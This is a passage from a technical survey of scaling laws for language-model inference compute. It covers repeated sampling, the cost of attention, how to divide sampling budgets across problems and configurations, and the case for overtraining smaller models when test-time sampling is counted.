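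The sampling method can matter more than model size. Wu and colleagues also tested a tree search called REBASE. The reward model scores partial solutions after each step, and the solver writes more continuations of those with high scores. With 32 solutions from this search, the smaller Llemma reached 46.8 per cent, slightly more than with 256 independent samples, while using about a seventh of the compute. This comparison also leaves out the compute used for scoring.

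### What attention adds to the cost

The 2N rule leaves out attention. This omission hardly matters for a GSM8K solution of 165 tokens, but reasoning models now write many thousands of tokens. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes small models seem to need far less compute than they do.

To write a token, a transformer uses stored numbers for every earlier token, called the key-value cache. The chip has to fetch this cache from memory again for each new token. It has to fetch the parameters too, but a busy server handles thousands of requests together, and one fetch of the parameters serves them all. Each sample has a cache of its own. Fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, so Sadhukhan and colleagues convert it into an equivalent number of FLOP. If the question itself is short enough to ignore, k samples of L tokens each cost

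2NkL + (g + I)·M·k·L²

Here M is the size of the cache per token, g is the number of attention heads that share each cached value, and I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch one value. The second term contains L² because the cache grows with every token, so later tokens take more work to generate than early ones. The researchers estimate that this term is 10 to 1,000 times as large as the first when current models write more than about 4,000 tokens.

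A model's key-value cache grows much more slowly than its parameter count. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache for 32,000 tokens is only 2.3 times as large (8 gigabytes versus 3.5). Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache size by about 18%.

This changes how many extra tokens a user gains by choosing a smaller model. By the 2N rule, if a model with 14 billion parameters writes 8,000 tokens, one with 4 billion could write about 28,000 for the same compute (Sadhukhan and colleagues give 24,000). When attention dominates, two models use the same resources if M·L² is equal, where M is the cache size per token and L is the number of tokens. The larger model's cache is about 1.35 times the size of the smaller one's, so the smaller model can write only √1.35 times as many tokens, or about 9,300, which is rarely enough to make up for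 being the weaker model.

They tested six or more sizes of Qwen3, between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2024 and other tests, first by lengthening a single solution and then by drawing more samples and measuring coverage. Under the new compute formula, it was best to increase model size to 14 billion parameters before adding tokens or samples. The 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even at accuracies below 40 per cent. Under the 2N rule, each size was the best choice over some range of budgets, and sampling small models repeatedly reached high coverage with the least compute. Choosing by the new formula reduced the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

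The threshold differs between model families. In a second family, the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 model, it was 7 billion parameters. Because each family has so few sizes, the true threshold could also be well below the size that performed best. Sadhukhan and colleagues based their calculations on a large data centre with Nvidia B200 chips, and note that smaller models may be the better choice on a personal computer, where fetching the parameters can be most of the work.

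Sparse attention can also make small models worth using again. Each new token uses only a limited number of cache entries, so compute grows in proportion to L rather than L². The budget must then be divided between the number of entries per token and the number of tokens generated. For Qwen3-8B with repeated sampling, the optimal number of entries grew by a factor of 1.18 and the optimal number of tokens by 1.74 with each doubling of the budget, which gives allocation exponents of 0.24 and 0.80. These figures come from an idealised method that always finds the most relevant entries and picks the best settings for each problem in hindsight, so a working system might need a different balance. A practical version, which selects entries in blocks, matched the accuracy of full attention with less than an eighth of the compute.

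### Many short attempts or a few long ones

Attention also affects how to divide tokens among attempts. Splitting one attempt of L tokens into k attempts of L/k tokens leaves the first term of the compute unchanged but divides the second by k. Short attempts can also run in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared longer solutions with majority votes over fixed-length solutions, using a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. Lengthening the solution used tokens more efficiently, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

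If the budget is simply a number of tokens, B, the choice is between different values of k with B/k tokens for each attempt. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt of t tokens solves a given problem. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p(t))^(B/t)

This is smallest when −ln(1 − p(t))/t is largest. The best attempt length therefore does not depend on B, as long as B covers at least one attempt of that length, and any further budget is best used for more attempts. For a single problem, the optimal number of attempts scales with B with exponent 1, and their length with exponent 0.

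A hypothetical example shows why splitting a small budget into many attempts fails. Suppose a model never succeeds within 20,000 tokens, but succeeds 10 per cent of the time within 100,000, 18 per cent within 200,000 and 50 per cent within a million. With a budget of 200,000 tokens, ten attempts of 20,000 all fail, while a single long attempt succeeds 18 per cent of the time. With a budget of a million, at least one of ten attempts of 100,000 succeeds 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a single long attempt.

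McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, made this comparison for six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They used five sets of tasks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of practical jobs on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software
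- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, in which a model answers medical queries and a second model marks the answers against physicians' criteria

Each model made up to ten long attempts at each task, with 5 to 30 million tokens allowed per attempt, including both tokens read and tokens written. It could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was correct. To evaluate shorter attempts without new runs, the researchers checked whether a correct answer had appeared within the first B/k tokens of the recorded attempts, for k = 1, 2, 5 and 10. The results measure coverage.

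| Tasks | Largest budget B | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| HLE | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

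Dividing the last column by ten gives the length at which short attempts become worthwhile, which is about 2,300 tokens on HealthBench, 22,000 on HLE and over 2 million on SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench and HLE, the model answers from what it learned in training, without tools. On the other three, it has to explore files, run programs and build on earlier results, and an attempt that ends too soon loses all of that work. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is too small to mean much, because the set had only 12 problems and the gain is a third of a problem for the average model.

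Some of the large gains on HealthBench and HLE probably come from using more compute rather than dividing it better. B is the maximum compute allowed, not the amount spent. The software stopped an attempt once the model had submitted equivalent answers three times in a row. Without feedback, this happened in 98 per cent of attempts on HLE and all attempts on HealthBench. A single attempt may therefore use only a small part of its allowance, while ten attempts use several times as much compute.

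Marking errors could also inflate these two gains, because ten attempts give a lenient marker ten chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues re-marked a sample with two stronger models and concluded that such errors did not explain the result.

On all five sets, newer models tended to gain less from splitting. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is −1 when every newer model gains less than every older one and 0 when there is no trend. It was −0.73 on TerminalBench, −0.60 on FrontierMath, −0.47 on both HLE and HealthBench, and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. With six models, chance would produce a trend as strong as the one on TerminalBench about 6 per cent of the time, and trends as weak as the other four more often. Because all five results come from the same six models, they are not independent confirmations of the trend.

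The trend may partly reflect that newer models already solve more tasks in a single attempt and have less room to improve. But this does not explain why splitting sometimes made results worse. At the largest budget on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. These models seem to have made progress late in long attempts, for example by correcting a failed approach. A long attempt can also include several submissions, and the chance to submit again after the first answer added, on average, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on HLE.

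A rule for choosing the number of samples therefore depends on how long each sample can be and how well the model uses that length. An exponent measured on short mathematics solutions from older models may be too high for a newer model working on long tasks.

### Which problems should get the samples

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, showed that giving every problem the same budget, as we have so far, wastes compute, because the best way to use it depends heavily on how hard the problem is for the model. By choosing a strategy for each level of difficulty, they matched ordinary best-of-N with less than a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra inference compute could make it outperform a model 14 times larger for the same total FLOP. They did not count the compute needed to estimate difficulty.

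The follow-up *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best strategy also depends on the reward model. A reward model trained on one solver's answers often scores another solver's inaccurately, so a user who changes either the solver or the reward model has to find the best strategy again.

It seems natural to give harder problems more samples, and many systems do. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, derives the best division and shows that this rule is often wrong. With p again the chance that one attempt solves a problem, define

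r = −ln(1 − p)

For small p, r is almost equal to p. The chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, is then e^(−rk). The aim is to choose the number of attempts k_i for each problem i so as to maximise the expected number solved,

Σ (1 − e^(−r_i·k_i))

with the total number of attempts fixed. An extra attempt at a problem adds about r·e^(−rk) to this sum. If that gain were larger for one problem than for another, moving an attempt to the first would solve more problems in total. At the best division, it must therefore equal some common value λ for every problem that gets any attempts:

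r·e^(−rk) = λ

(This λ has nothing to do with the earlier ratio of token lengths.) Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k = (1/r)·ln(r/λ) when r is above λ, and k = 0 otherwise

The budget determines λ. A larger budget allows attempts with smaller gains, so λ falls. To find which problems get the most attempts, differentiate k with respect to r:

dk/dr = (1 − ln(r/λ))/r²

This is zero at r = eλ, or about 2.7λ. Easier problems get more attempts below that point and fewer above it. Substituting the formula for k into e^(−rk) gives a remaining chance of failure of λ/r. With λ = 0.01, the best division is as follows.

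| r | Chance p per attempt | Best number of attempts k | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 35 | 50% |
| 0.027 | 2.7% | 37 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 23 | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 4.6 | 99% |

The hardest problem gets no attempts, because even a first attempt at it would add no more than the last attempt at each of the others. The easiest needs only four or five attempts. Most of the budget goes to the problems in between.

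For just the three problems with r = 0.01, 0.027 and 1, the best division uses about 41 attempts in total and solves 1.62 problems on average. An equal division gives each problem about 14 attempts and solves 1.44 on average, so its solve rate is 6 percentage points lower.

Bae found gains of a similar size in real data, mostly the recorded samples of Brown and colleagues. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the best division raised coverage by 5 to 8 points in most cases. Bae then tested two rules that favour hard problems, using the true value of p for every problem. The first gives each problem enough attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, up to a cap. The second makes k proportional to 1 − p. The last two columns show how much of the possible gain over equal shares each rule achieved.

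| Model and problems | Average p | Possible gain | 95 per cent rule | k proportional to 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% | −1% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% | 71% |

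The rules work when the budget is large relative to the problems' difficulty, since most problems then lie above r = eλ. They have almost no effect on hard sets. A problem with p = 1 per cent needs 298 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. If most problems are this hard and the average budget is 16 attempts, nearly all of them reach the cap and get equal shares.

In practice, estimating p requires samples. Bae tried replacing p with a similar model's success rates on the same problems. This added 3.3 to 6.6 points for the Pythia models on MATH but nothing for the larger Llama model on CodeContests.

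If an outside check can confirm success, the user can make one attempt at a time and drop each problem once it is solved. With no information to tell the problems apart, the best policy is to attempt the unsolved ones in turn. Bae compared this with Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values of p for each problem, draws one value at random from each range, and next attempts the problem with the highest draw. Thompson sampling raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14 to 27 per cent when the initial ranges came from a related model's records, but gave no improvement when every problem started with the same range.

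The gain depended on fairly accurate records. When Bae added noise to the records, the gain disappeared once their rank correlation with the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Strong language models that rated difficulty from the text alone reached correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models, and using their ratings gained at most 1.7 points. A checker that accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers also removed almost all of the gain, because hopeless problems were then counted as solved and left the pool. The approach therefore suits problems that developers run repeatedly, such as test suites, better than new questions from users.

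The results above assume that an attempt either succeeds or fails. They change when each attempt gets a continuous score and the user keeps the best one. In *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, Bae studied neural networks that look for short routes through a set of points. On problems like those in their training data, dividing the samples unequally among problems reduced the excess length of the routes by at most 2.5 per cent. When half of the problems were of an unfamiliar kind, the reduction was 12 to 13 per cent for the two networks that struggled with them and almost nothing for the one that did not. The gain depended on how much difficulty varied between problems, not on the average difficulty.

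### Mixing models and settings

A user who cannot tell which problems are hard can still improve on giving them all identical samples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, divide the samples for each problem among different configurations, meaning combinations of model, temperature and programming language. If configuration i solves problem j with probability p_ij and gets n_i samples, the chance of solving the problem is

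1 − Π (1 − p_ij)^(n_i)

where the product runs over all configurations. They illustrate this with two problems and two configurations, each of which solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. Ten samples from either configuration alone give an average success rate of 37.3 per cent. Five from each give 43.8, because both problems then get a fair number of useful attempts.

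The OSCA method first draws 50 samples per configuration for each of a set of training problems to estimate the probabilities of success. It then starts from a random division of samples among configurations and moves one sample at a time as long as the predicted success rate rises. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, four samples from the learned mix reached 72.0 per cent coverage. The best single configuration reached 70.2 per cent with 512 samples, 128 times as many.

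That comparison favours the mix, because it could draw on GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek models, while a single configuration had only one of them. The researchers also counted samples rather than FLOP, although the models may use different amounts of compute per sample. On LiveBench, which covers mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis, the mix reached 67.0 per cent with eight samples, and the best single configuration reached 65.2 per cent with the same number. The paper's headline figure for these tasks, 25 times less compute, fits a comparison with the default configuration better than a comparison with the best one.

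Learning the mix mattered mainly at small budgets. On LiveCodeBench, giving every configuration an equal share was 13 points worse than the learned mix with two samples but slightly better with 256 or more. With enough samples, an equal split gives every configuration several attempts, while a mix fitted to the training problems may leave out a configuration that a new problem needs.

### What one exponent hides

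Most exponents for inference come from giving every problem in a benchmark the same settings and averaging the results. The formula for k shows that such an average reveals little about individual problems. For the three problems from before, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the total budget from 41 to 359 attempts.

| r | Attempts with λ = 0.01 | Attempts with λ = 0.001 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
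| 0.01 | 0 | 230 | From nothing |
| 0.027 | 37 | 122 | 3.3-fold |
| 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5-fold |

The average number of attempts per problem rises 8.7-fold, the same factor as the budget, so its exponent is 1. Between these two budgets, the exponent is 0.56 for the middle problem and 0.19 for the easy one. The hard problem has no exponent because its attempts rise from zero to almost two thirds of the total.

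The same applies to the exponents for S that Singhi and colleagues measured on 128 MATH problems. An exponent of 0.57 describes how a common share should grow for that mixture of easy and hard problems. It could change if the benchmark had more hard problems, even with the same model and verifier, and it does not identify the problems on which the extra samples are wasted. Attempt length and model size raise the same difficulty, because a problem that needs 2 million tokens, or a larger model, adds nothing to the average until the budget is large enough to provide them.

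## Choosing model size and data when later samples are counted

The comparisons of model size so far used models that were already trained, but a developer who has not yet trained a model can choose its size and data with later use in mind. Every parameter adds to the compute needed for each token the model generates, so it can be worthwhile to train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's rule prescribes. How much smaller depends on whether the later tokens only add to total compute or also, as extra samples, raise the success rate.

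### Counting the tokens a model will serve

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the Chinchilla problem around. They fixed the training loss ℓ and asked which model reaches it with the least compute over its whole life:

minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write for its users. They assume that two models with the same loss attract the same demand, whatever their size. At the best point, no small trade between size and data can lower the total while keeping the loss at ℓ, which gives

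αA/N^α = (βB/D^β)·(1 + D_inf/(3D))

Without inference, the last bracket equals 1 and the equation reduces to Chinchilla's condition. Inference makes the bracket larger, so the size term must grow relative to the data term, which means training a smaller model on more text. The bracket reaches 2 at D_inf = 3D, where inference has used as much compute as training. The equations have no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

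| Tokens served | Best model for training alone | Best model with inference counted | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 7 billion parameters, 276 billion tokens | 5.4 billion, 367 billion | 2.6% |
| 1 trillion | 13 billion, 577 billion | 8.3 billion, 967 billion | 8.5% |
| 5 trillion | 30 billion, 1.56 trillion | 16.4 billion, 3.27 trillion | 16% |
| 10 trillion | 70 billion, 4.26 trillion | 41.6 billion, 7.92 trillion | 12% |

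In the top row, training the larger model takes 1.16 × 10²² FLOP and serving 200 billion tokens takes 0.28 × 10²², for a total of 1.44 × 10²². The smaller model takes 1.19 × 10²² to train and 0.22 × 10²² to serve, for a total of 1.41 × 10²². The rounded sizes give a saving of 2.4 per cent, close to the published 2.6. Both models have a predicted loss of 2.13. The saving is small because serving was only about a fifth of the larger model's total.

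The result for the same case changes when cost is measured in money instead of FLOPs. Training runs a chip at roughly half its peak speed, but generating text one token at a time can use as little as 1 per cent of it, so a FLOP of generation costs far more than a FLOP of training. At 2023 rental prices and the same demand of 200 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues found that the cheapest replacement for the 7-billion-parameter model has 2.9 billion parameters, trains on 929 billion tokens and costs 34 per cent less.

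Besiroglu and colleagues objected that the analysis relied on Chinchilla's faulty third fit and included no training runs. Sardana's team had trained 47 models by the time of the 2024 version, but the optima in the table still use the old coefficients. As a result, the ratio in the second column is 39 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 61 for the largest, instead of about 20. Under the corrected formula, the top row would start from 7 billion parameters and 144 billion tokens. The best replacement would have about 4.9 billion parameters and 216 billion tokens, and would save about 6 per cent. The faulty fit therefore understated the case for smaller models, at least in this row.

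The 47 models had 150 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest models were trained on more than 1,000. Loss kept falling up to the highest ratio, as did errors on a broad set of tests. De Vries had proposed in 2023 that below a critical size, about 30 per cent of the Chinchilla-optimal size, no amount of training text would let a model match the Chinchilla-optimal model's loss. Sardana and colleagues found no sign of this limit. The Chinchilla formula does imply one, because the size term of a small enough model can by itself exceed the target's margin above the irreducible loss. With the corrected coefficients, the limit is about 15 per cent of the Chinchilla-optimal size.

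When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of much longer training. Adding the longer runs raised α from 0.08 to 0.18 and β from 0.13 to 0.24, but even the full fit did not describe the smallest model's longest runs well. A developer who extrapolates from ordinary token-to-parameter ratios will therefore tend to expect too much from overtraining.

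*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach impractical because the developer has to know lifetime demand before training starts. How much a wrong forecast matters depends on how far the model is from the Chinchilla optimum. If nobody ever used the 5.4-billion-parameter model in the table, the developer would have wasted less than 3 per cent of its training compute. Sardana and colleagues recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data for a model that matches the 30-billion-parameter one and serves 10 trillion tokens. If nobody used that model, the waste would be 29 per cent.

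Bian and colleagues also show that parameter count alone does not determine inference speed. Qwen2.5-1.5B generates text faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers and less than half the parameters. They made a 3-billion-parameter model up to 42 per cent faster than Llama 3.2 of the same size, and slightly more accurate, by changing only its proportions.

### Adding samples to the loss law

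In the analysis by Sardana and colleagues, inference is purely a cost. A request uses one pass through the model, and a smaller model saves compute without doing anything better. Repeated sampling changes this, because a model half the size can make twice as many attempts for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into a law they call Train-to-Test scaling. It chooses N, D and the number of samples k together, under two limits:

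6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

C_inf is the compute for one question, counted as if each sample were one token long. If all models produce answers of equal length, longer answers multiply C_inf by the same factor for every model. Because training and sampling compute have separate limits, the law does not determine how to divide compute between them. It also does not require a forecast of lifetime demand, because it does not depend on the number of questions.

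Roberts and colleagues tried two versions. The version they call Approach 1 adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The loss here is no longer the loss on web text. With p_i again the chance that one sample solves question i, it is the average over the test questions of

−ln(1 − (1 − p_i)^k)

This is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one sample is right. With one sample, it is −ln p_i, the ordinary loss on the correct answer.

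This average differs from the negative logarithm of pass@k because it takes logarithms before averaging, which gives hard questions more weight. For the earlier pair of problems with p = 0.5 and p = 0.001, ten samples give a loss of 2.3, while the negative logarithm of pass@10 is 0.68. Roberts and colleagues point out that their loss is never smaller than the negative logarithm of pass@k, and argue that minimising the first therefore minimises the second. That does not strictly follow, since an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same. The second version is therefore a useful check.

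### Why the best model shrinks

If the developer spends both budgets fully, D = C_train/(6N) and k = C_inf/(2N). The loss then depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C_train)^β + G·(2N/C_inf)^γ

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The left side is the gain from making the model one per cent larger. The right side is the resulting loss from having to train on one per cent less text and make one per cent fewer attempts. Chinchilla's condition includes only the loss from less text. Adding the loss from fewer attempts means the left side must be larger at the optimum, which requires a smaller N.

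The size of the shift depends on how much sampling matters. The illustration below uses the corrected Chinchilla fit at Gopher's training budget, with C_inf set to the compute of one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. The values of G are made up, and γ = 0.35.

| G | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 19 | Not counted |
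| 0.1 | 23 billion | 4.2 trillion | 190 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.7 billion | 56 trillion | 33,000 | 41 |

The condition also explains why the best ratio rises with the training budget. As C_train grows with C_inf fixed, the data term shrinks towards zero but the sampling term does not. The best size then approaches a ceiling at which αA/N^α = γG/k^γ:

N_max = (αA/γG)^(1/(α+γ)) · (C_inf/2)^(γ/(α+γ))

In the last row of the table, this ceiling is 1.9 billion parameters. Unless the sampling budget grows, a developer near the ceiling should use any further training compute to train on more data, not to enlarge the model. The allocation exponent therefore falls towards 0 for model size and rises towards 1 for data.

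Following Chinchilla's rule under a fixed sampling budget can even hurt performance, because each increase in training compute leads to a larger model, which can make fewer attempts. In the fits by Roberts and colleagues, performance at equal inference compute improved steadily with training compute for models chosen by the new law, but not for Chinchilla-optimal models.

### Modelling the success rate directly

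Approach 2 predicts pass@k itself. A simple route would be to convert the predicted loss into an average success probability p and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k. That overestimates pass@k because it treats all questions as equally hard. Roberts and colleagues instead let p follow a Beta distribution whose shape depends on the Chinchilla loss L(N, D):

μ = θ₂ / (1 + exp(θ₁·(L − θ₀))) and ν = exp(θ₃ + θ₄·L)

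Here μ is the average success probability of one sample, which rises along an S-shaped curve to at most θ₂ as the loss falls. The number ν describes how tightly the questions cluster around that average, with a small ν meaning that many are very easy or very hard. The Beta parameters are a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν, and the formula derived earlier for the average failure rate gives

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

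Fitting has two stages, first for the five constants in the loss and then for the five values of θ. As before, replacing k with C_inf/(2N) applies the sampling limit.

The two versions differ in how training affects the value of a sample. In the loss version, going from one sample to 20 lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the success-rate version, the failure rate with k samples eventually falls as k^(−a), where a depends on the loss and therefore on N and D. Both versions lead to heavy overtraining, but the success-rate version leads to more.

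### The evidence from 106 checkpoints

To fit the laws, Roberts and colleagues used 106 checkpoints, or saved models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters and about 50 million to 120 billion training tokens. Porian and colleagues had already trained 85 of them for their study of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla. Those 85 don't reach the number of tokens per parameter that is optimal under the new law, so Roberts's team trained 21 more with the same settings and much more text per parameter. The largest training budget was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a small fraction of the compute used to train Gopher.

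Every model was tested on eight tasks. Four are existing tests: LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, and three sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA). The other four, written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each contain 1,000 short completions such as "The capital of Egypt is Cairo".

To test extrapolation, they fitted both versions to the 85 ordinary checkpoints and predicted the performance of the overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8 per cent for the loss version and 8.4 per cent for the success-rate version, but these errors are not directly comparable because the versions predict different quantities. Both predicted somewhat better performance than the overtrained models achieved, the same bias that Sardana and colleagues found in fits to ordinary ratios.

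They also compared the models directly at the largest training budget, with C_inf = 2 × 10⁹ FLOP. On each task, the best of the new overtrained models beat the checkpoint they treated as Chinchilla-optimal. The sample counts in this table come from k = C_inf/(2N), and the pass@k formula allows fractional k.

| Task | Overtrained model | Samples | Pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | Samples | Pass@k |
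|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37 million | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 37 million | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 37 million | 27 | 1.4% | 901 million | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 149 million | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611 million | 1.6 | 0.07% |

These results are the strongest evidence in the study because they do not depend on either fitted law. The margins need careful interpretation, however, because the 901-million-parameter model used for comparison in five of the eight tasks was too large even by Chinchilla's standard. It had only about five tokens per parameter, while the rule of 20 calls for a model of about 460 million parameters at this training budget. The LAMBADA comparison is the fairest, because its larger model had 21 tokens per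 parameter.

At the other end, the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and performed best on six tasks. Judging by the range of training data, it was the smallest model trained at this budget, so the optimum for those tasks may be even smaller.

### How far developers already go

Roberts and colleagues extended their fits to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times their largest training budget, and both versions recommended extreme ratios of tokens to parameters there. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts compared the forecast with LFM2.5-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Liquid AI had trained on 28 trillion tokens. Its 80,000 tokens per parameter are close to the forecast trend. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 440 billion tokens.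 Nobody has trained the alternatives that would show whether Liquid AI's ratio was the best one.

Most released models are far less extreme. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 290 per parameter. Roberts and colleagues mistakenly give this as 290 times the recommended ratio, but it is 14 times the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Finetune*, count 1.8 trillion tokens and get 13 times. The same mistake affects the figure of 857 times for Gemma-7B, which had 857 tokens per parameter, or 43 times the recommended ratio.

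In practice, the supply of text limits how much further overtraining can go. Under Chinchilla's rule, a training budget 100 times larger needs 10 times as much text, but near the ceiling on model size it needs 100 times as much. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues note that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text, and ask how to train a model when data are fixed and compute is plentiful. They found that repeating the data more often and adding parameters led to overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training text at the expense of new text. With much stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small), loss fell steadily as models grew. A developer who has run out of text would therefore put extra compute into a larger model, which is the opposite of overtraining.

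### After fine-tuning

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining before they release it, and Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Roberts and colleagues tested whether this effect cancels the advantage of overtraining. They fine-tuned all the checkpoints on the training questions for ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA, once with the loss computed on both questions and answers and once with it computed only on answers.

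The best ratio fell somewhat but stayed well above Chinchilla's, and the overtrained models still did better in all six comparisons. On SciQ the relative gap narrowed sharply. Before fine-tuning, the overtrained model had a pass@k of 1.2 per cent and the Chinchilla-optimal model 0.22 per cent. After fine-tuning on answers only, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters reached 66.8 per cent with 12 samples, and a 347-million-parameter model reached 57.6 per cent with about three. A small model can make more attempts with the same compute, but the extra attempts help much less when a few samples already solve most questions.

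This was light fine-tuning, with the same number of training passes for every model, and the law does not include its compute. An audience member at the talk pointed out that heavy post-training can make a model's answers more accurate but also more alike, which helps when k is small and may hurt when it is large. Roberts agreed that the law does not cover this and suggested adding post-training as another quantity to optimise.

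### What the tasks leave out

Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability that each model assigned to one reference answer, without drawing any samples. A model gets credit only for writing that exact answer, and a correct answer in other words counts as wrong. Scores on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25 per cent, can therefore be as low as 0.07 per cent. Roberts said in the talk that the team chose simple tasks with one clear answer because the probability of a correct answer, p, is hard to estimate when a problem has many valid solutions.

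The low scores also help explain the result. If p is the probability that a single sample is correct, pass@k is close to kp when kp is small. With k = C_inf/(2N), the best model is then the one with the highest p/N. On OpenBookQA, the table implies that p is about 0.05 per cent for the 37-million-parameter model and 0.27 per cent for the 901-million-parameter model. The larger model is about five times as likely to be right on each attempt, but each attempt takes 24 times as much compute.

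A small model does better in such a comparison whenever p grows more slowly than N. That is plausible for easy tasks such as naming a capital city. On harder problems, p can be practically zero below some model size. For example, no Pythia model solved any of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts. The study could not include such tasks because none of its models had more than 901 million parameters.

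Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. The earlier verifier accepts one in 100 wrong answers. If every OpenBookQA question has the average success probability, these mistakes do little harm at 27 samples, because the verifier usually accepts nothing. With unlimited samples, a random pick from the accepted answers would be right 5 per cent of the time for the small model and 21 per cent for the large one. Someone with a flawed verifier and a large sampling budget should therefore choose a larger model than the law gives. The cost formula also leaves out attention and verification, which both reduce the small model's advantage, and Roberts and colleagues list a more realistic cost model among their next steps.

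### Whether samples help every model equally

The term G/k^γ in the loss version contains neither N nor D, so it assumes that extra samples reduce the loss equally for every model. This is roughly right for very hard questions. When kp is small, the loss is about −ln p − ln k, so extra samples lower it by the same amount whatever the model. The assumption fails for easier questions. Going from one sample to ten lowers the loss by 2.3 when p = 0.001 but by only 0.7 when p = 0.5, because the loss is already low. Training makes hard questions easier for the model, so the value of extra samples must depend on training.

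Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured this dependence with real samples. They used eight checkpoints for each size of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and drew at least 16,384 solutions to each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems. For each k, they fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E(k) + K(k)/C^(α(k))

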